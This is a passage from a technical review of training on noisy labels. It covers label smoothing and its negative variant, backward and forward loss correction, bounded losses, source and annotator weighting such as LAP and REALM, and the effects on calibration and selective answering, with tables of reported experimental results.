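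"Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions" also considers making the penalty weak early in training and stronger later, since a network should learn quickly at first and overfits mainly towards the end. That would suit noisy labels, which networks tend to memorise late, but the paper's experiments tested general performance, not resistance to wrong labels.

### Why random noise already smooths the labels

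Lukasik and colleagues reported in 2020 that label smoothing helps models trained on noisy labels. According to *A Gift from Label Smoothing* (2022), they attributed this to smoothing partly correcting the labels and shrinking the model's weights. The smaller weights make sense because smoothing caps the gaps between scores, and smaller gaps need smaller weights. They also studied distillation, in which a student model trains on a teacher model's outputs. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) reports that they found a teacher trained with smoothing helpful when the data were noisy.

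At first, little theory explained why label smoothing helps. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) remarked that there was little explanation beyond the general idea of being "conservative" with noisy labels. However, *An Investigation of how Label Smoothing Affects Generalization* (2020) had derived a best smoothing rate and reported that experiments with several kinds of label noise supported it.

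Wei and colleagues objected in *To Smooth or Not?* that smoothing loses its advantage when the noise rate is high, because random noise already smooths the labels. As the previous section showed, such noise shrinks every class's probability by the same factor and then adds the same amount to each. Smoothing does the same, so with K classes, a noise rate of ε has the effect of smoothing at a rate of εK/(K − 1). With four classes and 40% noise, that rate is 0.53, several times the usual 0.1. The effect shows up only in the average over many similar stories, some labelled correctly and some not. Pereyra and colleagues used it deliberately. They randomly corrupted a tenth of the training words, which lowered perplexity slightly, from 78.4 to 77.7. Smoothing also lowered perplexity.

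If the noise has already flattened the average label, smoothing flattens it further. Wei and colleagues therefore asked which rate r, applied to the noisy labels, has the same effect as the best rate on clean labels, r*. Take two classes whose labels flip with the same probability e. Noise multiplies the difference between the two average targets by 1 − 2e, and smoothing multiplies it by 1 − r. The result should be 1 − r*, so (1 − r)(1 − 2e) = 1 − r*, which gives

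r = (r* − 2e)/(1 − 2e)

Suppose the best rate on clean labels is 0.2, which means a target of 0.9 for the true class.

| Noise rate e | Best rate r | Target for the given label | Target for the other label | Average target for the true class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.944 | 0.056 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | −1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.9 |

At a noise rate of 5%, a little label smoothing still helps. At 10%, the noise already smooths the labels enough, so no further smoothing is needed. At 30%, the noise smooths them too much, and the best smoothing rate is negative.

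A negative rate sharpens the labels. Its targets of 1.5 and −0.5 aren't probabilities, but they still define a loss, which is 1.5 times the cross-entropy for the given label minus half the cross-entropy for the other one. Both terms decrease as the model moves probability from the other label to the given one. Wrong labels have an equally strong effect in the wrong direction, but in a large group of similar examples the correct majority outweighs them. With 30% noise, the average target for the true class is the intended 0.9 (0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.5).

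If the best smoothing rate on clean data is zero, any amount of random noise makes the best rate negative. Negative smoothing is then equivalent to correcting the loss for a known noise rate, the subject of the next section.

### How well negative smoothing works

Wei and colleagues tested the idea on AG News, a collection of news stories in four topics. They replaced labels at random and measured accuracy on clean test data. Training on clean data worked best without smoothing, so they set r* to zero and calculated the other rates from the multi-class version of the formula.

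| Wrong labels | Rate from the formula | Accuracy with ordinary smoothing (r = 0.2) | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy at the formula's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 87.8% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| 10% | −0.15 | 87.0% | 87.8% | 88.0% |
| 20% | −0.36 | 85.7% | 86.8% | 87.8% |
| 30% | −0.67 | 83.5% | 85.2% | 87.2% |
| 40% | −1.14 | 81.0% | 82.4% | 86.4% |

With the smoothing rate set by the formula, accuracy fell by less than two points as the noise rose from 0 to 40%. Ordinary smoothing was less accurate than no smoothing in every row, but using the wrong negative rate reduced accuracy much more. A rate of −1.14 on clean labels gave an accuracy of only 72.4%. Someone who badly overestimates the noise rate would therefore be better off leaving the labels unsmoothed.

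Ordinary smoothing did help on photographs. With 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong at random, Wei and colleagues report accuracies of 86.5% for plain cross-entropy, 90.2% for ordinary smoothing and 89.1% for negative smoothing. With 60% wrong, the figures were 74.0%, 75.0% and 77.8%. These are each method's best test accuracies, which favours methods with an extra setting to tune. Lukasik's finding that smoothing helps still holds in these image experiments, and the case for a negative rate is strongest when random noise is heavy, so the two sides of the dispute are closer than they first appear.

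Memorisation may explain why images and news stories gave different results. The formula assumes that the labels of many similar examples average out, but a large image network can fit each photograph separately. Capping confidence then helps even when the average label is already soft.

The choice of sign mattered less in most tests with human labels. On the noisiest human labels for CIFAR-10, accuracy was 77.7% with plain cross-entropy, 82.8% with ordinary smoothing and 83.0% with negative smoothing. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, negative smoothing had a clearer lead (58.6% compared with 55.8%).

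Negative smoothing has a serious practical problem, which Xia and colleagues describe. For a single example with targets of 1.5 and −0.5, the loss is

−1.5 log p + 0.5 log(1 − p)

where p is the probability of the given label. As p approaches 1, the second term falls towards minus infinity, so the loss has no minimum and the model gains without limit from becoming more certain. In one of Wei and colleagues' own measurements, on a small dataset, the average loss fell to about −62,000. A model that can fit individual examples will collect this reward for wrong labels as well as right ones.

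Wei and colleagues handle this by training with ordinary cross-entropy until the model has learned the main patterns, then switching to the negative rate. This warm-up is essential. In a CIFAR-10 test with 20% of the labels moved to one particular wrong class, using a rate of −0.4 from the start of training gave 19.7% accuracy, while using it after the warm-up gave 89.6%. Xia and colleagues, however, could not reproduce the published experiments or get training runs stable enough to study, and they note that other users also reported instability. The formula is sound under its assumptions, but there is weaker evidence that the method is reliable in practice.

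### Smoothing and systematic errors

The averaging argument also requires errors to fall evenly on the wrong classes. Wei and colleagues show that, with two classes and unequal noise rates, a second error term remains after smoothing. This term makes the model too confident in the class whose labels are more reliable and not confident enough in the other.

Both kinds of smoothing work less well against systematic errors. Suppose there are four topics and, as in the previous section, a rule wrongly labels 90% of certain trade stories "Africa". Smoothing at 0.1 lowers the model's confidence in "Africa" from 0.9 to 0.835, but the model still answers "Africa". Smoothing also lowers confidence on the rest of the test set, where the model is right 95% of the time, from 0.95 to 0.88. If the trade stories make up a tenth of the test set, the ECE rises from 0.09 to about 0.15. A system that answers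 whenever its confidence is above 0.8 still gives all the same wrong answers.

Negative smoothing makes the model more confident in the same mistake. At a rate of −0.4, the average target for "Africa" is 1.4 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.16. This is above the maximum probability of 1, so training pushes the model towards complete certainty. Choosing the rate well can help only if most labels on that kind of text are right.

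### Effects on calibration

*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) provides the best-known evidence that smoothing reduces overconfidence when the labels are clean. Smoothing improved calibration as well as accuracy. The better probabilities also improved beam search, which builds a translation or other output by keeping several of the most probable partial versions.

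The same study found that networks trained with smoothing were much worse teachers for distillation. Smoothing had pulled the training examples of each class into tight clusters inside the network, which removed information about how examples of one class resemble another. For example, a photograph of a lorry that looks a little like a bus ends up close to all the other lorries. This did not harm the network's own predictions, but a student learns partly from these resemblances. The result is in some tension with the finding that a smoothed teacher helps when the data are noisy, though sharp predictions do more harm when the teacher has memorised wrong labels.

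Label smoothing improves calibration only if the model is already overconfident. For the film review in the previous section, random noise had lowered the model's probability from 0.95 to 0.77. Smoothing at 0.1 lowers this further, to 0.9 × 0.77 + 0.05 = 0.74, which makes the underconfidence worse. A smoothing rate of −0.67 would bring it back to 0.95. Laya, the model in the previous section, was overconfident after training on clean labels and underconfident after training on noisy ones, so ordinary smoothing would probably have helped only in the first case.

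Wei and colleagues report that negative smoothing makes a model more confident when it is right and less confident when it is wrong. But they use an unusual measure of confidence, which is the probability of the true class minus the average probability of the other classes, calculated for each example. When a model is wrong, this measure is lowest if the true class gets no probability, even if the model is certain of a wrong answer. They acknowledge elsewhere that a negative rate may make a model confident in its predictions "including wrong ones".

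### Effects on selective answering

Label smoothing harmed selective answering in Xia and colleagues' image classifiers, as the first section mentioned. They found the same in a model that labels each pixel of a street scene, and higher smoothing rates did more harm. This is surprising because selective answering depends on the order of a model's confidence scores, and smoothing replaces every target probability p with (1 − α)p + α/K, which keeps the target probabilities in the same order.

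They attribute this to the model fitting some examples better than others. Suppose the model gives its top answer a probability of 0.95 on two training examples, but that answer matches the label on only one. With four answers and a smoothing rate of 0.1, smoothing changes the gradient on the top score by 0.1 × (1 − 1/4) = 0.075 where the answer matches, which pushes the score down. Where it doesn't match, the change is 0.1 × (0 − 1/4) = −0.025, which pushes the score slightly up. Smoothing therefore lowers confidence most where the model is right, and the scores of right and wrong answers move closer together.

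Xia and colleagues measured the size of the effect using unfamiliar pictures. They trained a standard network, ResNet-50, on photographs from ImageNet, then tested it on a mix of 40,000 photographs and 50,889 sketches of the same kinds of object. They kept only its answers for the tenth of the pictures on which it was most confident.

| Smoothing rate | Errors on accepted photographs | Errors on accepted sketches | Overall error rate |
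|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 of 7,940 | 74 of 1,148 | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 174 of 7,422 | 296 of 1,666 | 5.2% |
| 0.2 | 225 of 6,808 | 549 of 2,280 | 8.5% |
| 0.3 | 258 of 6,726 | 647 of 2,362 | 10.0% |

Even the usual smoothing rate of 0.1 almost tripled the errors among accepted answers. The smoothed networks accepted more sketches, which they had not trained on, and got more of them wrong.

The evidence for text is weaker. Xia and colleagues trained LSTMs, an older kind of language network, to classify IMDB film reviews. The version trained with label smoothing made fewer errors overall but more among its most confident answers. However, they used a smoothing rate of 0.6, far higher than normal, and describe the experiment as small-scale. None of these training sets had deliberately corrupted labels, so it is unclear how smoothing affects the ranking when many labels are wrong.

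Xia and colleagues found that most of this damage can be undone after training with a method Cattelan and Silva proposed in 2024. The method divides a model's scores by their overall size and uses the largest result as its confidence. Xia and colleagues explained that it works because, in a smoothed model, wrong answers tend to have a higher top score than right answers with the same probability. Suppose the two leading scores are 4 and 1 for one picture, and 6 and 3 for another. Ignoring the other classes, the gap is 3 both times, so both pictures get a probability of 0.95. Dividing the top score by the square root of the sum of the squared scores gives 4/√17 = 0.97 for the first and 6/√45 = 0.89 for the second. The second picture, which is more likely to be misclassified because its top score is higher, now ranks lower.

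The correction needs held-out examples to choose how to measure the overall size of the scores. It had little effect on networks trained without smoothing, and it missed some confident errors in the street scenes. The rescaled scores are no longer probabilities, so they help with deciding when to abstain but cannot replace calibrated confidence.

### Smoothing every token of a language model

A language model picks each token from its whole vocabulary, so smoothing spreads probability over many more options. With 100,000 tokens and a rate of 0.1, the target is 0.900001 for the given token and 0.000001 for each of the others. The best score gap is 13.7 instead of 3.6. The cap on confidence applies to each token, so its effect compounds over longer answers. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a combined probability of 0.35, even if every one is right.

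The uniform distribution also makes less sense here. After "the capital of France is", "Lyon" is a more plausible mistake than a fragment of computer code, but smoothing gives them the same target probability. A model that matched these targets exactly would pick an arbitrary token about one time in ten if it sampled from its full distribution, though not if it always chose the most probable token.

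Smoothing has nonetheless done well against the overconfidence that instruction tuning can cause. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), discussed in the previous section, proposed it for that purpose. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined whether the problem and the remedy carry over to languages with little or no tuning data. They tuned three open models, Gemma2-2B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on collections of example conversations, once with ordinary labels and once with a smoothing rate of 0.1. They then tested the models on two multiple-choice benchmarks, each with the same questions in every language: GlobalMMLU in 42 languages and MMLU-ProX in 29. They measured a model's confidence as its probability for each candidate answer, rescaled so that the probabilities added up to 1.

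GlobalMMLU has four options per question, and the results on it are averages over all its languages. OpenHermes and Tulu 3 are two of the tuning collections.

| Model and tuning data | Accuracy before tuning | Accuracy, ordinary labels | Accuracy, smoothed labels | ECE before tuning | ECE, ordinary labels | ECE, smoothed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, OpenHermes | 32.6% | 37.2% | 37.0% | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.044 |
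| Gemma2-2B, Tulu 3 | 32.6% | 35.9% | 36.0% | 0.051 | 0.185 | 0.043 |
| Mistral-7B, OpenHermes | 35.4% | 37.2% | 37.4% | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.043 |
| Mistral-7B, Tulu 3 | 35.4% | 39.1% | 39.4% | 0.041 | 0.066 | 0.046 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, OpenHermes | 43.1% | 43.9% | 43.8% | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.032 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Tulu 3 | 43.1% | 44.0% | 44.1% | 0.023 | 0.073 | 0.038 |

Ordinary tuning worsened calibration in every row, and label smoothing reversed most or all of the change with almost no loss of accuracy. The effect was largest for Gemma, the smallest model. In Yorùbá, which the tuning data did not contain, ordinary tuning raised confidence without changing accuracy. Label smoothing noticeably reduced this overconfidence.

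Results on MMLU-ProX, which has up to ten options per question, were less uniform. Ordinary tuning improved Mistral's calibration, lowering its ECE from about 0.15 to 0.13. Smoothing lowered the ECE in all six comparisons, but only from 0.159 to 0.153 for Llama tuned on OpenHermes. Accuracy in that comparison rose from 25.9% to 35.0%, far more than in any other, and Huang and colleagues do not explain why.

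The low ECE values don't show that the models were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, because a model with a constant confidence, like the earlier example at 0.69, can also have a low ECE. Huang and colleagues did not report how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, and Xia and colleagues' results are a reason to check. Huang and colleagues also did not test the certainty expressed in a model's wording, which is what chatbot users usually see.

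## Correcting the loss for estimated error rates

Label smoothing softens every label by the same amount, whether it is correct or not. Someone who knows how often the labels are wrong, or which annotators make the mistakes, can adjust the loss to account for this. In theory, the model then learns the same probabilities it would have learned from correct labels, which corrects both accuracy and calibration. In practice, the error rates are estimates, and a bad estimate can make the model overconfident. Some losses need no estimate, but they also tend to raise confidence.

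### Backward correction

In 2013, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, worked out a loss for two classes whose average over noisy labels equals the ordinary loss on the true ones. If annotators flip both classes with probability e, the corrected loss for an example is

[(1 − e) × loss for the given label − e × loss for the other label] / (1 − 2e)

With e = 0.3, this is 1.75 times the loss for the given label minus 0.75 times the loss for the other. To check that the errors cancel, let A be the ordinary loss for the true class and B the loss for the wrong one. The label is right 70% of the time, so the average is

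0.7 × (1.75A − 0.75B) + 0.3 × (1.75B − 0.75A) = A

These are also the weights that negative smoothing gives when the best smoothing rate on clean labels is zero.

The corrected loss is right on average, but it varies a lot between single examples. Suppose the model gives the true class a probability of 0.9, so A is 0.11 and B is 2.30. With e = 0.3, the corrected loss is −1.54 if the label is right and 3.95 if it is wrong. With e = 0.45, the weights grow to 5.5 and −4.5, and the two losses become −9.78 and 12.19. Both pairs average 0.11, but at 45% noise it takes about 19 times as many examples as at 30% to estimate that average equally precisely. At 50%, the labels carry no information and the formula divides by zero.

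Natarajan and colleagues also proposed a simpler fix for unequal error rates, which weights the two labels differently. Suppose annotators mislabel 30% of positive reviews but only 10% of negative ones. A "negative" label is then less trustworthy, and the method gives "positive" labels a weight of 0.6 and "negative" labels 0.4. This puts the boundary between the two answers back in the right place, but it doesn't repair the probabilities. A review that is certainly positive gets the right label 70% of the time, and with these weights the model learns a probability of (0.6 × 0.7)/(0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.78. (The paper does call its losses "classification-calibrated", but this means that lowering the loss also lowers the error rate. It has nothing to do with confidence.)

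### Forward correction

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, extended backward correction to any number of classes by multiplying the losses by the inverse of the transition matrix T. They also studied an alternative that leaves the labels alone and adds the noise to the model's predictions. For a given label i, the forward-corrected loss is

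−log Σⱼ Tⱼᵢ pⱼ

The sum is the probability that the noisy label would be i if the model's probabilities pⱼ for the true class were correct. In the earlier film-review example, annotators flip 20% of the labels, which turns a true probability of 0.95 into a label frequency of 0.77. If the model predicts 0.95, the sum is 0.77 and matches the label frequency, so the model learns 0.95 instead of 0.77. Predictions after training use the model's own probabilities, without the matrix.

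With the right matrix and unlimited data, both corrections lead to the same model as clean labels would, but they behave very differently on a single example. Suppose there are two classes, 20% of labels are wrong, and the model gives the label in the data a probability of only 0.01. Cross-entropy pushes that label's score up with a strength of 0.99. Backward correction pushes harder, at 1.32, and forward correction barely pushes, at 0.03. Under the forward loss, a label that contradicts a confident prediction already has a probability of about 0.2, so there is little to gain from changing the prediction. The forward loss never goes below zero, but it still falls as the model moves towards the given label, so it slows memorisation without ruling it out.

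### Where the transition matrix comes from

To estimate the matrix, Patrini and colleagues first train an ordinary network on the noisy labels. For each class, they then look for an example that the network assigns to that class with very high confidence, and assume that it truly belongs there. They use the network's output for that example as the flip probabilities. If the clearest technology story gets probabilities of 0.80 for "technology", 0.19 for "business" and 0.01 for "sport", those numbers become the technology row of the matrix. Finally, they train again with the corrected loss.

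This works only if the network is already reasonably calibrated, with probabilities that match the frequencies of the noisy labels. Patrini and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify. A network that has memorised its labels will give the clearest technology story a probability near 1. The estimated matrix then contains almost no noise, so the correction barely changes the loss.

They tested the corrections on IMDB film reviews and on photographs, and measured accuracy on clean test data. In the reviews, they flipped 40% of the labels for one sentiment and 5% for the other. In the photographs, they changed 60% of a class's labels to a similar class, for five of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 and all 100 classes in CIFAR-100.

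| Data and network | No correction | Backward, true rates | Backward, estimated rates | Forward, true rates | Forward, estimated rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, simple word model | 58.1% | 82.1% | 77.0% | 80.9% | 73.0% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 71.4% | 83.6% | 82.3% | 84.7% | 84.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 32 layers | 53.6% | 74.3% | 66.7% | 87.6% | 77.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 44 layers | 17.1% | 36.8% | 18.5% | 68.4% | 15.9% |

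With the true rates, forward correction recovered the right answer even though most of the labels in a class were wrong, which no amount of label smoothing can do. On CIFAR-100, the whole benefit disappeared when the network estimated the rates, possibly because there are few images per class. The image results come from single runs. The gains are much smaller when noise is mild. With 10% of IMDB labels flipped at random, forward correction with the true rate raised the simple model from 84.6% to 85.3% and made the LSTM slightly worse.

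Correction helped less with real errors. On Clothing1M, the million images with keyword labels, Patrini and colleagues calculated the matrix from images that had both a noisy and a checked label. Forward correction raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.8%. Training on the 50,000 checked images alone gave 75.2%, and training first with forward correction and then on the checked images gave 80.4%. They didn't run the same two stages with an uncorrected loss, so it isn't clear how much the correction contributed. If there are enough checked labels to estimate the matrix well, it's probably worth training on them too.

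### Losses that need no estimate

A bounded loss limits the damage from wrong labels without requiring an estimate of the noise rate. The simplest is the mean absolute error, which is 1 − p, apart from a factor of 2, when the model assigns probability p to the given label. Cross-entropy grows without limit as p approaches zero, whereas 1 − p never exceeds 1.

The mean absolute error also has a convenient property under random noise. Over all K classes, the values of 1 − p always add up to K − 1, whatever the model predicts. With a noise rate of ε, the average loss is therefore

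(1 − εK/(K − 1)) × (loss on the true label) + ε

The noise shrinks the loss and adds a constant, but the same model is still best. This holds for any ε below (K − 1)/K, even if its exact value is unknown.

Generalised cross-entropy, or GCE, is a compromise between the two losses:

(1 − p^q)/q

GCE is the mean absolute error when q = 1 and approaches cross-entropy as q approaches zero. It raises the given label's score with a strength of p^q × (1 − p), which is the strength under cross-entropy multiplied by p^q. The table compares the losses for two classes, with a noise rate of 20% for the two corrections.

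| Model's probability for the given label | Cross-entropy | Backward | Forward | GCE, q = 0.7 | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.32 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.23 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Under a bounded loss, a label to which the model assigns a very low probability has little effect on training. This helps if the label is wrong, but a correct label on an unusual example has just as little effect. If the model assigns a probability of 0.01 to the correct label "positive" for a sarcastic review, it learns from that label about a hundredth as fast with mean absolute error as with cross-entropy. With 100 classes, the problem affects every example, because an untrained model assigns each class a probability of about 0.01.

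Patrini and colleagues had this problem with the sigmoid loss, which for two classes equals 1 − p. Training stopped improving too early, so they had to add a normalisation layer to make the loss usable. Even then, a 14-layer network trained with it on clean CIFAR-10 labels reached only 76.0% accuracy, compared with 87.8% for cross-entropy. On the IMDB reviews with heavy label noise, the sigmoid loss did much better than cross-entropy (72.8% against 58.1% with the simple word model), but both corrections beat it.

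Bounded losses are bad for calibration. If the labels on a kind of review are positive 77% of the time, the average absolute error is lowest when the model predicts "positive" with a probability of 1. For GCE, the odds p/(1 − p) at the minimum are the label odds raised to the power 1/(1 − q), which gives p = 0.98 when q = 0.7. This is close to the true 0.95 in the film-review example only because the noise had lowered the share of positive labels from 95% to 77%. With clean labels that are positive 80% of the time, a model trained with GCE would learn to predict "positive" with a probability of 0.99.

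### Weighting the sources

The methods described so far treat all labels of a class alike. Datasets often record where each label came from, which can be more informative than the class. In *Training Neural Networks on Data Sources with Unknown Reliability*, Capstick, Palermo and colleagues (2022) consider a dataset with ten sources, one of which mislabels half its examples. A label picked at random has a 5% chance of being wrong, but one from the bad source has a 50% chance.

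Their method, called LAP, relies on networks fitting correct patterns before they memorise errors, so an unreliable source tends to have a higher loss early in training. LAP keeps a counter C for each source, starting at zero. It compares the source's average recent loss with the losses of the other sources. If it is higher than their average by more than a set margin (0.8 standard deviations in most of the experiments), C goes up by one, and otherwise it goes down by one, though never below zero. Training then multiplies the source's contribution by

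1 − tanh²(0.005 × C)

A source's weight falls from 0.79 at a counter of 100 to 0.42 at 200 and 0.07 at 400, so the model learns from every source at first and gradually ignores the bad ones.

Capstick and colleagues split the IMDB reviews into ten artificial sources and gave four of them random labels. Ordinary training reached 65.0%, a method that trains two networks to select examples for each other reached 67.2%, and LAP reached 72.0%. These are the best test accuracies from each run, so they overstate how well all three methods perform. With the original labels, LAP scored about the same as ordinary training. LAP can't help if every source is equally noisy. Capstick and colleagues also raise a more worrying case, in which a source has an unusually high loss because it covers a minority group. LAP would then reduce the influence of correct labels for the people the model has learned least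 about.

### REALM and annotators of differing skill

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, apply a similar idea to fine-tuning language models. They give each annotator i an expertise βᵢ between 0 and 1 and treat each label as a mixture of the model's prediction and a random guess among K options:

probability of label y = βᵢ × p(y) + (1 − βᵢ)/K

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. This is forward correction for random noise with a separate noise rate for each annotator, except that REALM learns the rates and the model at the same time and needs only the annotators' identities.

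An annotator's estimated expertise rises when the model gives their label a probability above 1/K, where K is the number of options, and falls when the probability is lower. With four options and a label the model gives a probability of 0.02, the gradient raising that label's score is 0.41 if the annotator's expertise is 0.9, but only 0.009 if it is 0.1. Labels from annotators with low estimated expertise therefore have little chance of changing the model's predictions later, and a model that assigns high expertise to the wrong annotators early in training could fail to correct the error.

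Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on Flan-T5, a family of fairly small language models, using four datasets with individual annotators' labels. They kept only the annotators who agreed most and least with the reference labels. In one setting each text had a single label, and in the other the model trained on all of them. They compared REALM with majority voting and with the Dawid–Skene method, which uses agreement between annotators to estimate each one's error rates and then picks the most likely label. These are the accuracies for the 250-million-parameter model:

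| Dataset | One label: ordinary training | One label: REALM | All labels: ordinary training | All labels: majority vote | All labels: Dawid–Skene | All labels: REALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks | 84.7% | 92.4% | 84.6% | 84.9% | 91.6% | 93.5% |
| Toxicity | 63.7% | 67.8% | 70.8% | 66.6% | 69.9% | 73.1% |
| Film-review sentences | 84.2% | 87.0% | 88.2% | 86.7% | 88.6% | 89.3% |
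| Emotions | 62.1% | 62.5% | 61.3% | 61.6% | 60.6% | 61.5% |

REALM did best on the first three datasets. The single-label results matter most in practice, because voting is impossible with only one label per example. REALM made no difference on the emotions dataset, where trained annotators were all about equally good. Picking the best and worst annotators widens the differences in reliability that REALM depends on, so an ordinary pool of annotators would probably show smaller gains.

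Another experiment used three simulated annotators on five multiple-choice question sets. REALM beat ordinary training in 152 of 162 settings, by 5.0 points on average. The most dramatic result was on PIQA, a set of two-option questions about everyday physics, where the largest model scored 76.5% with REALM and 26.3% without it. Two of the three annotators were right 10% of the time. The paper describes them as near-random, but guessing between two options is right half the time, so these annotators were reliably wrong, and ordinary training taught the model to copy them. REALM probably avoided this because the model's existing knowledge was enough for it to favour the good annotator. The result also depended on tuning. With the medium-sized model, learning the expertise values too slowly cut REALM's accuracy on PIQA from 65.7% to 40.9%.

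The learned expertise values ranked the annotators correctly in every dataset. On four-option science questions, annotators with true accuracies of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 got values of 0.84, 0.02 and 0.02. On PIQA, the good annotator got only 0.28.

### Errors that depend on the example

A transition matrix and an expertise value both describe averages, so they handle systematic errors poorly. The earlier rule, for example, mislabels 90% of certain business stories as "Africa". If these are a tenth of all business stories, the matrix entry for business becoming "Africa" is 9%. If real stories about Africa always get the right label, forward correction lowers the model's confidence in "Africa" on the affected stories only from 0.90 to 0.89, so the model still gives the wrong answer. A bounded loss is worse, since GCE with q = 0.7 would raise that confidence to 0.999.

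REALM also tested what it calls systematic errors, in which an annotator's wrong answers are always shifted from the correct one by a fixed number of options. The wrong answer can be predicted from the annotator and the true answer, but it doesn't depend on what the question is about. The test is also weaker on two-option questions, because the specified shift brings one annotator back to the correct answer. That would explain why ordinary training scores exactly the same on PIQA with all three groups of annotators.

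In *From Theory to Decision Rule*, Xu, James and Ryu (2026) made a more direct comparison using medical images. They trained small image networks on a few expert labels plus many labels from BiomedCLIP, a model that matches medical images with text, then replaced BiomedCLIP's errors with random ones at the same rate. They measured AUC, the chance that a network scores a positive image above a negative one. BiomedCLIP's errors lowered AUC by 0.09 to 0.11 more than random errors did on tissue samples, and by 0.08 to 0.20 more on skin photographs. On chest X-rays they were slightly less harmful than random errors, because a rough judgement of "abnormal" is still somewhat informative about many different diseases.

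Xu and colleagues also tried GCE on the skin photographs. With 1,000 expert labels, adding BiomedCLIP's labels made the network worse. GCE and the method with two networks recovered 0.11 to 0.13 of the lost AUC, but leaving out the bad labels was still better. Neither method changed the number of expert labels at which BiomedCLIP's labels stopped being useful.

Researchers have tried to let the matrix vary between examples. Li and Zhu describe an approach that learns a separate matrix for each part of an image and combines them into one for the whole image. This is closer to how people make mistakes, but it requires estimating much more and still relies on finding examples whose true class is clear.

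### What a wrong estimate does to calibration

The experiments above measured accuracy or AUC, not calibration, so only theory supports the claim that these corrections repair a model's confidence. The theory also shows that the repair is sensitive to the noise rate the user assumes. For the film review with a label frequency of 0.77, the corrected probability is (0.77 − e)/(1 − 2e), where e is the assumed noise rate. The true rate of 20% gives 0.95. Assuming 10% gives 0.84, which leaves the model underconfident. Assuming 25% gives 1.04, which is too high to be a probability, so the model's output gets as close to 1 as it can. The model predicts "positive" in all three cases, so measuring accuracy would not reveal the problem.

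REALM's estimate on PIQA is an error of this kind. An annotator who is right 90% of the time on two-option questions should have an expertise of 0.8 in the mixture. With the learned value of 0.28, the highest probability the mixture can give any label is 0.28 + 0.36 = 0.64, so the model gets closest to the annotator's 90% by being as certain as possible. Ghiasvand and colleagues warn against reading the expertise values as accuracies, especially on two-option tasks, but the underestimate should also make the fine-tuned model overconfident.

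### Why this fits open-ended text badly

These corrections are easiest to apply with a short, fixed list of labels. REALM has the model answer with a single letter and ignores the rest of the vocabulary. A transition matrix for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would have ten billion entries, most of them meaningless. The flip probability also depends on the surrounding text. "Lyon" is a plausible mistake for "Paris" after "the capital of France is", but not in a sentence about the Eiffel Tower. Whole answers are harder still, because there are too many to list and several may be right. The random guess in REALM's mixture also has no obvious counterpart for whole answers, because a careless annotator writes a bad paragraph rather than a random string of tokens.

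Bounded losses and source weights can at least be calculated for free text. GCE works token by token, but a model trained with it would be slow to learn the rare names and numbers that a factual answer needs. If the model gives a correct surname a probability of 0.0001, the GCE gradient with q = 0.7 is only about 0.2% as large as the cross-entropy gradient. LAP would have to distinguish wrong sources from difficult ones, since a collection of mathematical proofs has a higher loss than small talk even if every line is correct. Preferences between two answers suit these corrections better because they reduce the problem to two classes.

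## Using what the model learns before it memorises errors

The corrections in the previous section need an estimate of how often the labels are wrong. Another group of methods uses information from the model being trained. Early in training, a network predicts the true class even for many examples with random wrong labels, so when an early prediction disagrees with a label, that is evidence against the label. This evidence depends on the accuracy of the early predictions. If the model has already learned a systematic error, its predictions will be treated as evidence against the correct labels.

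### Early stopping with noisy validation labels

Early stopping tracks accuracy on a validation set, which is a set of examples held back from training, and keeps the version of the model that scores highest. The validation labels usually come from the same annotators as the training labels, so they contain the same share of errors. With random noise, this matters less than one might expect. If a model's true accuracy is a, there are k classes and the noise rate is ε, the share of noisy labels it matches is

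a × (1 − ε) + (1 − a) × ε/(k − 1)

With four classes and 40% noise, a model with a true accuracy of 90% matches 55.3% of the labels, and one with a true accuracy of 80% matches 50.7%. The better model still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 10 points to less than 5, so small differences between models can easily go undetected on a small validation set.

Zhu's (2025) thesis, *Understanding, Combating, and Leveraging Imperfect Data in Natural Language Processing*, which includes the BERT experiments described earlier, confirms that early stopping works for random noise. With 40% random errors in the news topic labels, BERT's accuracy on clean test data peaked quickly, then fell as the model memorised the errors. A validation set with noisy labels was enough to stop training near the peak. More complex methods mostly slowed the later decline.

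Systematic errors affect the validation labels too. For example, the rule from earlier sections labels 90% of certain business stories "Africa". On those stories, a model that has learned the rule matches 90% of the validation labels, while a model that correctly answers "business" matches 10%. Early stopping will therefore select the model that has learned the error. Zhu found that language models often fit rule-based errors faster than correct labels, and concluded that early stopping in such cases needs at least a small validation set with correct labels.

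Early stopping can also leave the model underconfident, as an earlier section explained.

### Bootstrapped targets

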